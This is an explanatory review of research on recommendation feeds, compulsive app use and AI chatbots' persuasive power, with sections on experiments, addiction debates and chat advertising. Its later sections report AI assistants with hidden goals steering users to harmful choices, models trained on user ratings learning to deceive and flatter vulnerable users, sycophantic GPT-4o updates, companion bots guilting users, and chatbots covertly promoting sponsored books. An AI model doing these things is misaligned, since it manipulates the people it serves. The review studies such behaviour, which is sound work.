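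Studies of YouTube have had similar results. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then kept imitating the user, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos on average, which suggests that much of people's partisan viewing comes from their own choices. To test effects on opinions, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and slanted its recommendations for some of nearly 9,000 participants. They found limited effects on participants' views about policy. Stray and colleagues warn that experiments on simulated platforms may not carry over to ordinary use, and a short session on an unfamiliar site may not show the effects of using YouTube for years.

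Researchers have disagreed about how much the Meta results prove. One objection is that the company controlled access. Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an outsider, titled his account of it in *Science* "Independence by permission". Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised another objection in a 2024 letter to the same journal, arguing that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in its ordinary feed. If so, the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual. This wouldn't make the measurements wrong, but it would make them a weaker guide to the effects of Facebook's algorithm in a normal month.

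Gauthier and colleagues make a more basic objection, which applies even if Meta did everything properly. The experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. Doing the same on X also produced no change.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the algorithm's effects persist. If an algorithm affects people mainly when they first use it, partly by changing whom they follow, removing it later will have little effect. This would also fit experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, losing both the ranking and the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving reduced self-reported support for Trump relative to his opponent, although that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

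But the persistence of followed accounts can't explain all the null results. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the content people saw from like-minded sources, including ones they already followed, and found no effect. If followed accounts kept people's opinions in place on Facebook, showing less of their content should have had some effect. People might hold on to opinions after the posts that formed them have gone, but nobody has directly tested this other kind of persistence.

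Differences between platforms probably matter too. X attracts people who want political news. About a third of posts in Piccardi and colleagues' sample concerned politics or social issues, and the researchers had excluded the quarter of otherwise eligible users whose feeds contained hardly any such posts. An algorithm has less political content to rearrange in a Facebook feed that consists mainly of family photos and recipes. Timing may matter as much. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a change to a chronological feed and found that it reduced retweets on average but increased them in about a third of months. The simulation didn't cover opinions, but if the effect on retweets can change direction from month to month, the results of a seven-week experiment in one summer may partly reflect that summer's news.

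The experiments also changed and measured different things. The X and Meta studies agree on the outcomes they both measured, and neither found that switching the algorithm off changed polarisation. The X study found effects on opinions about current events, which are easier to shift than party loyalty. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings towards the other party, but they targeted the posts most likely to affect those feelings. Replacing a whole ranking system changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content but less incivility.

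Chance could explain part of the disagreement. The effects on warmth in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, like those of Stray and colleagues' rankers, were only just statistically significant. A fluke is less likely because Ro'ee Levy had earlier found that subscribing people to news from the other side also narrowed the gap, by about one point. Gauthier and colleagues' overall result is statistically stronger, since it would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time if there were no effect, but it comes from a single experiment on 1,206 people that nobody has repeated.

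A better test would randomly assign people to a feed when they first join a platform, then survey their opinions over several years. Twitter had done something close to this by keeping some users on the chronological feed since 2016, but Huszár and colleagues reported only which tweets users saw.

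## Repeated rewards, habit and compulsive use

A feed can also change how often people open an app and how long they stay, sometimes beyond what they intended. Use is compulsive when it continues even though the person wants to stop or cut down. Critics blame compulsive use on a set of features that most large apps now share, including the personalised feed.

### How the features work together

Suppose a woman opens an app to watch one video a friend sent her. When the video ends, autoplay starts another, so she keeps watching unless she decides to stop. Infinite scroll loads more posts before she reaches the bottom of the page, so the page has no natural end. The personalised feed fills each new slot with whatever a model predicts she is most likely to watch. If she closes the app, a notification may bring her back, and the company can use the same kind of model to choose the message and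 when to send it.

The features depend on one another. Autoplay wouldn't keep many people watching if the next video were dull, and a well-chosen video is less tempting if the viewer has to search for it. In *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, a review of this research, Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue that no feature is addictive on its own. They expect the combination to have the strongest effect on people who are tired, bored or upset.

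There is little direct evidence on notifications. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalysed a week-long Netflix experiment on about 2,000 members, in which push messages clearly increased engagement. The experiment compared sending a message with not sending one, so it can't show how much a company gains by predicting the best moment to send one. Sending more messages can also backfire, as in the Facebook test mentioned earlier.

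### Variable rewards, in theory and on real feeds

The usual explanation for endless scrolling comes from experiments in which animals press a lever for food. On a variable-ratio schedule, food arrives after an unpredictable number of presses. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, animals and people respond faster and more persistently on this schedule than when every response earns a reward, and they take longer to stop once the rewards end.

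A simple calculation suggests why. If every press has produced food, a single empty press is strong evidence that something has changed. But if each press has a one-in-ten chance of producing food, ten presses in a row will all be empty 35% of the time, so a run like that is only weak evidence of a change. Slot machines pay out in a similar way. On this theory, a swipe corresponds to a press and a funny video to the food.

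Recommendation systems often mispredict what a user will like, so good videos arrive irregularly among mediocre ones even if nobody programs the feed to be unpredictable. This pattern resembles a variable-ratio schedule, but engineers have not calibrated it. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes the lack of direct evidence that recommendation algorithms implement such a schedule.

The best data on real platforms concern posting. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. When Instagram users had recently been getting more likes, they waited about 18% less time (roughly eight hours) before posting again. The paper also reports a 25-minute experiment in which 176 people posted memes and received likes they thought came from other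 participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post earned 0 to 9 likes than when it earned 10 to 19.

This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post. It doesn't test the slot-machine theory, because the number of likes was random in both conditions and only the average changed. Lindström and colleagues also say that their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive.

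Rewards only partly explain when people post on social media. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of how 2,696 Twitter users timed their posts. The best model combined learning from likes with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at the usual rate whatever the response. Frequent posters relied more on habit. Neither the strength of a person's habit nor the speed at which they learned from likes was significantly related to their well-being.

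The theory that unpredictable rewards keep people using an app is mostly an assumption when applied to watching rather than posting. Ge and colleagues call it "incompletely tested" for short videos, because unpredictability is mixed with novelty, video quality and a feed that adapts to the viewer. A cleaner test would show two groups the same videos, spacing the best ones evenly for one group and randomly for the other. If the theory is right, the second group should keep swiping for longer.

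### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists can measure compulsive use without determining how it arises. They define addiction as habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both in *Digital Addiction* (2021).

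In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the person couldn't override it immediately.

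The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After it ended, people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This is what you would expect if using the apps is habit-forming. But a lasting change isn't necessarily a sign of harm, since regular users may also be learning to get more out of an app.

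The limits are better evidence of a self-control problem. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks, which would make little sense if they expected to stop when they wanted to.

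Habit adds to the effect of self-control problems over time, so the researchers used a model to estimate the long-run effect. Suppose temptation adds 20 minutes to a person's use each day, and each extra minute on one day adds half a minute the next. Her extra use eventually settles at 20 + 10 + 5 + … = 40 minutes a day. When the model included habit formation, estimated from the payment experiment, the estimated effect of self-control problems rose from 22 minutes a day to 48, or 31% of all use.

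The 31% figure therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade, and it includes time in web browsers, which people also use for things other than social media. The participants were volunteers, though the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, so a tool hidden in a settings menu would probably have less effect.

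The effect also varies widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a later summary, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A person can use an app too much and still be better off with it than without it. The researchers put the average loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, while other estimates value the total benefits of a single platform in the United States at $50 billion or more a year.

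### Separating the prediction from the design

Allcott and colleagues' experiment changed neither the feed nor the interface, so it can't show which of them kept people in the apps. Other experiments have isolated the effect of prediction on time spent.

The largest of these experiments, reported in Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), was run with an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. For a month, two million users received randomly chosen posts while six million kept the personalised feed. Time on the platform fell by 35%, but the number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, so people also spent less time on each post. The most affected users reported spending more time on other apps.

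Smaller changes to what an app recommends can also increase use. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reports that replacing some of the editors' choices in a children's reading app with personalised stories raised total use by 14%. *WatchLens* (2026) changed only how an app chose recommendations on the page where people watched videos, and kept the interface, the main feed and the pool of 1,000 short videos the same. Recommending similar videos lengthened sessions.

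A field experiment on another short-video platform shows how a recommender's predictions can make an attempt to reduce use backfire. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen group. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. The researchers' explanation is that some users liked celebrity videos, and the recommender learned from their reactions to show them more.

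These experiments measured use but did not establish that the extra use was compulsive. A child who reads more because the stories are better isn't losing control. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome of the bedtime campaign as a better match between videos and viewers, though some of those viewers may have preferred to sleep.

Researchers have less evidence on removing design features. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues (2025) asked 76 Netflix users to watch with autoplay on or off, and found that turning it off shortened viewing sessions. Their experiment isolated the effect of autoplay on a service where people choose a series and watch long episodes. Ge and colleagues found few experiments that do this for short-video apps.

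More often, researchers have added interruptions to an infinite feed. Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025) note in *Scrolling in the Deep* that such prompts help at first, but that people become desensitised to them. *Can't Stop* (2026) tried a more gradual method. After 15 minutes of uninterrupted scrolling, spots began to cover the screen. The 3,000 spots appeared over about three and a half minutes, 90% of them in the last 30 seconds. This method tests whether an obstacle can end a session, but not whether the person would have scrolled for so long if the feed had an end.

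Existing studies can isolate the effect of prediction on time spent, but they don't separate its effect on compulsive use from that of the interface. An experiment could separate the two by assigning people to one of four versions of an app, which would combine personalised or random videos with autoplay or a continue button. It would also need to ask people in advance how long they wanted to stay. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if people deciding in advance would choose to go without it, and merely engaging if they would keep it.

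### What the companies found

In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on leaked documents from Facebook's own research, in which about one user in eight described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. Facebook replied that problematic use is not the same as addiction, and that people have similar problems with televisions and smartphones.

Lawsuits have since made more of this research public. In October 2024 NPR reported on internal TikTok documents quoted in a complaint by the state of Kentucky. TikTok had tested a tool that prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use, and their average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment had a much larger effect, probably because people had chosen them and they were hard to override. TikTok said the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated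 documents out of context.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings in which American school districts described a 2020 study by Meta. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The plaintiffs allege that Meta dropped the research because of these results. Meta said it stopped the research because the method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

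Meta and TikTok have a point that the documents were quoted selectively, since lawyers choose the ones that help their case. Participants who knew they were giving up Facebook may also have expected to feel better. But the companies have the complete studies and far better data than any outsider, so they could respond by publishing them. The documents are strong evidence that the companies knew many users had trouble controlling their use, but weaker evidence that a particular feature caused it.

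### Does quitting make people feel better?

Published experiments found effects in the same direction as Meta's study, though the effects are small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, published in 2025, describes two large experiments before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 SD. Either change would move someone from the median of the control group to about its 52nd percentile. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis.

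Reducing use without quitting has had similar results. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the payment improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The limits reduced use by less and had no significant effect on the index. Reviews of smaller trials are somewhat more positive. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* cites an earlier review in which five of seven randomised trials found a significant reduction in depression.

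These trials may miss harms that build up over years and benefits that people lose when they leave. Participants also leave while their friends stay, which could make them feel left out. The effect might be larger if everyone in a group of friends cut down together. A new trial described in *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* will therefore assign whole groups of young friends. According to its protocol, most earlier trials were short and relatively few included anyone under 18.

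### The dispute over the word "addiction"

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case about addictive design, but psychologists still disagree about whether "addictive" is the right word. Gambling is the only behavioural addiction in the addictions chapter of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. The World Health Organization also lists gaming disorder. Neither classification settles the scientific question, and the DSM-5 dates from 2013, before short-video feeds became common.

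The strongest case for the word "addiction" is the similarity to gambling. Some people keep using social media despite serious harm, try to stop and fail, and feel distressed when they can't use it. The experiments add evidence that doesn't rely on self-diagnosis. Participants accepted a cost to restrict their own future use, and temporarily reducing use had lasting effects, as economists would expect with cigarettes.

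Critics reply that the same signs are common in ordinary habits. Before the experiment, 84% of Allcott and colleagues' participants often or always showed at least one sign that the survey classed as moderate addiction, and 41% showed at least one classed as severe. One sign was checking a phone on waking, which more than 70% did often or always. A measure on which most adults show signs of addiction can't identify the few who need treatment. People also struggle to eat well and exercise, which few would call an addiction.

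Time spent is an equally poor guide to problematic use. An hour of scrolling instead of sleeping may be worse for a teenager than three hours of talking to friends. Ge and colleagues therefore define problematic use by loss of control and interference with daily life, and don't treat it as a formal diagnosis.

Much of the public argument concerns young people, for whom the evidence is weakest. In *Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note that use for more than three hours a day is linked to depression and anxiety. But depressed teenagers may turn to their phones for comfort, and poor sleep or trouble at home could cause both depression and heavy use. Studies that question people only once can't separate these explanations. Ge and colleagues point out the same weakness in recent studies linking short-video use to poor attention.

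There is better evidence than these correlations that social media causes harm. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. The timing makes it unlikely that the result arose because unhappy students were drawn to Facebook. However, the study can't isolate the effect of predictive ranking, because Facebook had no algorithmic feed then, and its subjects were college students rather than children.

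Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not for the vast majority of users. She argues that using the term precisely strengthens the case against platforms, because calling everyone an addict shifts attention from the apps' design to individual diagnoses. The wide spread in Allcott and colleagues' estimates supports her distinction between users and suggests that a platform can waste a good deal of people's time without making most of them ill.

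## Messages and conversations that AI adapts to the individual

Feeds and advertising systems choose among existing items. A language model can also write new ones, so the choice is no longer limited to the versions a company can afford to produce. The 2017 beauty campaign described earlier used a small set of advertisements for extraverts and introverts. A model could write a different advertisement for each of the 3.1 million people the campaign reached.

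A chatbot can also change its approach partway through a conversation. If a user rejects its argument, it can ask for her objection and answer it, which an advertisement cannot do. Users also tell chatbots things that a feed would have to infer. A feed might guess from someone's pauses that she is worried about money, but a person who asks a chatbot how to deal with a debt says so outright. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), assistants can also draw on memory of earlier conversations, settings pages where users describe themselves, and data from connected apps.

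Prediction and selection can work in a conversation much as they do in a feed. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one the model predicted would be most persuasive.

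### What personal facts add

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 people in total, these messages had significantly more influence than messages that weren't personalised. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no such benefit when they had a model write political messages using readers' demographic details. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they agreed that their result wasn't conclusive, because they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

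Personalising a message can also backfire if the profile is wrong. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Since predictions of personality are rough, a company that relied on them would send many people the wrong message.

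In a debate, a model can use facts about a person when it responds to what they have just written. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 ten-minute online debates with 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

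Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a person ended up closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher than in debates between two people without the facts (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 with the facts and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human opponent's, a difference that chance could easily produce.

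The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data argued better than people did, but it doesn't show how much the data helped. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found a calculation error and, in an *Author Correction*, withdrew their original conclusion that the six facts made the difference. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 with the facts had 49% higher odds than GPT-4 without them, with a 95% interval from −3% to +128%.

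### What made chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were large enough to detect small benefits. They ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and included 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how many points each change added to the average effect.

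| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message written by it | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different training | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted persuasiveness, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
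| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Personal information added the least, although the models had each person's explanation of their view and, in some versions, nine other facts such as age and party. No way of using this information added more than one point. That figure covers only information supplied in advance. Every chatbot could also adapt to what people said during the conversation, which may explain part of the advantage over a written message. But a nine-minute conversation also contains more arguments than a 200-word message, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

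The changes that worked best tended to increase the number of factual claims. Instructing the model to use facts was more effective than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

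Giving people evidence engages their judgement, but much of this evidence was wrong. An automated check, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

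The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones. Even so, nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so a conversation can look like a reasoned argument while giving the listener little chance to judge it.

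Newer models don't all respond to these instructions in the same way. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, telling the models to use facts reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 to 13 percentage points and slightly increased the effects of the other three models.

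The same experiment compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds on whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised support by 20 points on average and the video by 14. The chatbots may have been more persuasive because they said more, typically writing about 600 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. They also already had the person's attention, which a campaign has to pay for.

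Instructing a model to be accurate can limit the harm. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, models allowed to lie could raise belief in a theory substantially, as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative than the ones that debunked them. But a prompt to provide only accurate information made the models far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Correcting the false claims afterwards also reversed their effect.

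### From a survey to everyday use

The best models are now more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared them with champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the models moved people's views about five points further than the human experts did, across nearly 20,000 conversations. The models also got people to give more real money to charity. However, Tadepalli argues that there is no sign of such effects outside studies.

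*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, suggests why. Researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people to use it. The chatbot behaved normally for four weeks so that users could come to trust it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers used it to covertly try to change some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Those users' views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 51st percentile. At the end, some people who had used the unmodified chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. Their views shifted by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 64th percentile.

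The study attributes the gap to how rarely persuasive conversations arise naturally. It concludes that a company wanting a large effect would have to persuade people openly, which regulators and users could notice more easily. Part of the gap may exist because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. Openness may also weaken persuasion, as disclosing the intent to persuade did in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with a GPT-5.6 chatbot.

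These results are encouraging for politics, which few people discuss with an assistant unprompted, but less so for purchases and personal problems. A user who asks which laptop to buy, for example, is herself starting a conversation that could persuade her.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested what happens when an assistant secretly works against the person asking for advice. They asked 233 people to decide either on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or on how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker, for example, might be cheap to buy but need a subscription that eventually put the user over budget.

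Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One group used a neutral assistant that was meant to benefit the user. Another used a manipulative assistant, which was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. Both assistants had the user's personality scores.

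People switched to a harmful option in 42% of the emotional cases with the manipulative assistant, compared with 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, the rate was just over 60% with the manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, it was 36% according to the paper's abstract and 28% according to its results section. Giving a third assistant a list of established manipulation techniques didn't make people switch more often.

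Most people didn't seem to realise that the assistant was manipulating them. Among those making purchases, 87% found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. Only 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, and 8% did in the emotional cases. The researchers hadn't asked about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious than said so.

The experiment is convincing evidence that an AI with a hidden goal can give advice that works against the user's interests. But the participants had no money at stake and couldn't look up the products, which had no brand names, so the results are a poor guide to how often such advice would mislead people spending their own money.

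Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model needs manipulative tactics to have such effects. The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. In some conversations, the researchers told Gemini to use tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. In others, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

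In the policy conversations, a language model used as a judge identified manipulative tactics in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under the first set of instructions and 8.8% under the second. But the two sets of instructions often led to similar changes in people's beliefs and actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other people and raising doubts about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and Gemini may, for instance, have appealed to guilt in conversations that were already going badly.

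Success also depended on the subject and the country. Compared with the cards, Gemini did best on investments and worst on supplements. When its instructions forbade deception, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences about supplements. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Developers therefore can't assume that a result for one subject in one country holds for others, or infer from the number of manipulative replies how many people those replies will sway.

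### Learning manipulation from users' approval

In these experiments, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal. A model can also learn to manipulate people without being given one, if its training rewards replies that users like.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

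An invented example shows why. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that 70% of users in both groups approve of an honest reply. A flattering but harmful reply wins approval from 95% of the vulnerable users but only 20% of the others. Flattering everyone would reduce overall approval to 21.5%, while flattering only the vulnerable users would raise it to 70.5%. Training that maximises approval will therefore favour flattering only the vulnerable users, if the model can recognise them from what they write. A company that checked only average approval would see a slight improvement.

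The long-horizon recommenders described earlier gain by changing people over time, but a model trained this way only has to find people who already respond. The experiment used simulated users, so it can't show how many real people would reward harmful flattery. More safety training and automatic filtering of bad examples helped in some tests but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

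OpenAI encountered a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising poor ideas and encouraging their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. It later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in A/B tests, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

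Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have a more direct interest in keeping people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied 1,200 real goodbyes on six popular apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One app never did this, so such replies are avoidable.

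The researchers then tested these replies on about 3,300 American adults. After people said goodbye, the manipulative replies increased their activity by up to 14 times. People seemed to stay out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would leave the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. A company that counted only the extra messages would miss this. The study doesn't establish whether the companies designed the replies or the models learned them in training.

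### Advertising in chat assistants

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that the programme reached 89 countries and had over 100,000 advertisers. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

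*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains how ChatGPT chooses an advertisement. A language model interprets what the user wants from several of her messages, and the system runs an auction. Meta's auction, described earlier, relies heavily on predictions from past behaviour, while OpenAI's can also use what the user says she needs.

OpenAI says it labels advertisements and that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says it tries to keep advertisements out of conversations in which people are emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). This rule is sensible, but software that recognises vulnerable people could also help a company target them.

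There is little public evidence of how well these advertisements work. OpenAI has publicised a finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer credited to ChatGPT advertisements than it typically paid through search advertising, but this comparison doesn't measure uplift. A measurement company reported a statistically significant increase in sales for another brand, Dose. OpenAI is also exploring experiments that compare regions.

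OpenAI is also moving from showing advertisements beside conversations to letting users talk with an advertiser's chatbot. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, announced a test of these chatbots, called Sponsored Agents, which businesses pay for and users can reach after clicking on an advertisement.

Meta uses what people discuss with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and advertisements on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It announced the change in October 2025, with a start date of 16 December. Someone who talks about hiking might see an advertisement for boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to target advertisements. The change didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that it would keep advertisements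 out of its assistant, Claude.

### Noticing a sponsor's influence

People may find it hard to notice when a sponsor influences the assistant's answer itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

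The last column of the table shows what share of the books people identified as promoted were actually sponsored. People who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
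| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first in a chat had little effect, so the experiment gives no reason to expect advertisements in ChatGPT to redirect most people's choices if OpenAI keeps them separate from the answers. A Sponsored Agent is more like the chatbot with labels, because the user knows that a business is paying but still gets her information from a model that the business may have told to sell something.

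The models rarely invented facts. They added warnings to the descriptions of unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly, and both patterns predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did. A user would have to know the unsponsored books well to notice what the chatbot had left out.

The labels' small effect wasn't statistically significant, but the true effect could be a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labels about two weeks after the unlabelled version, with new participants, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. It is too early to conclude that labels are useless, though most people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

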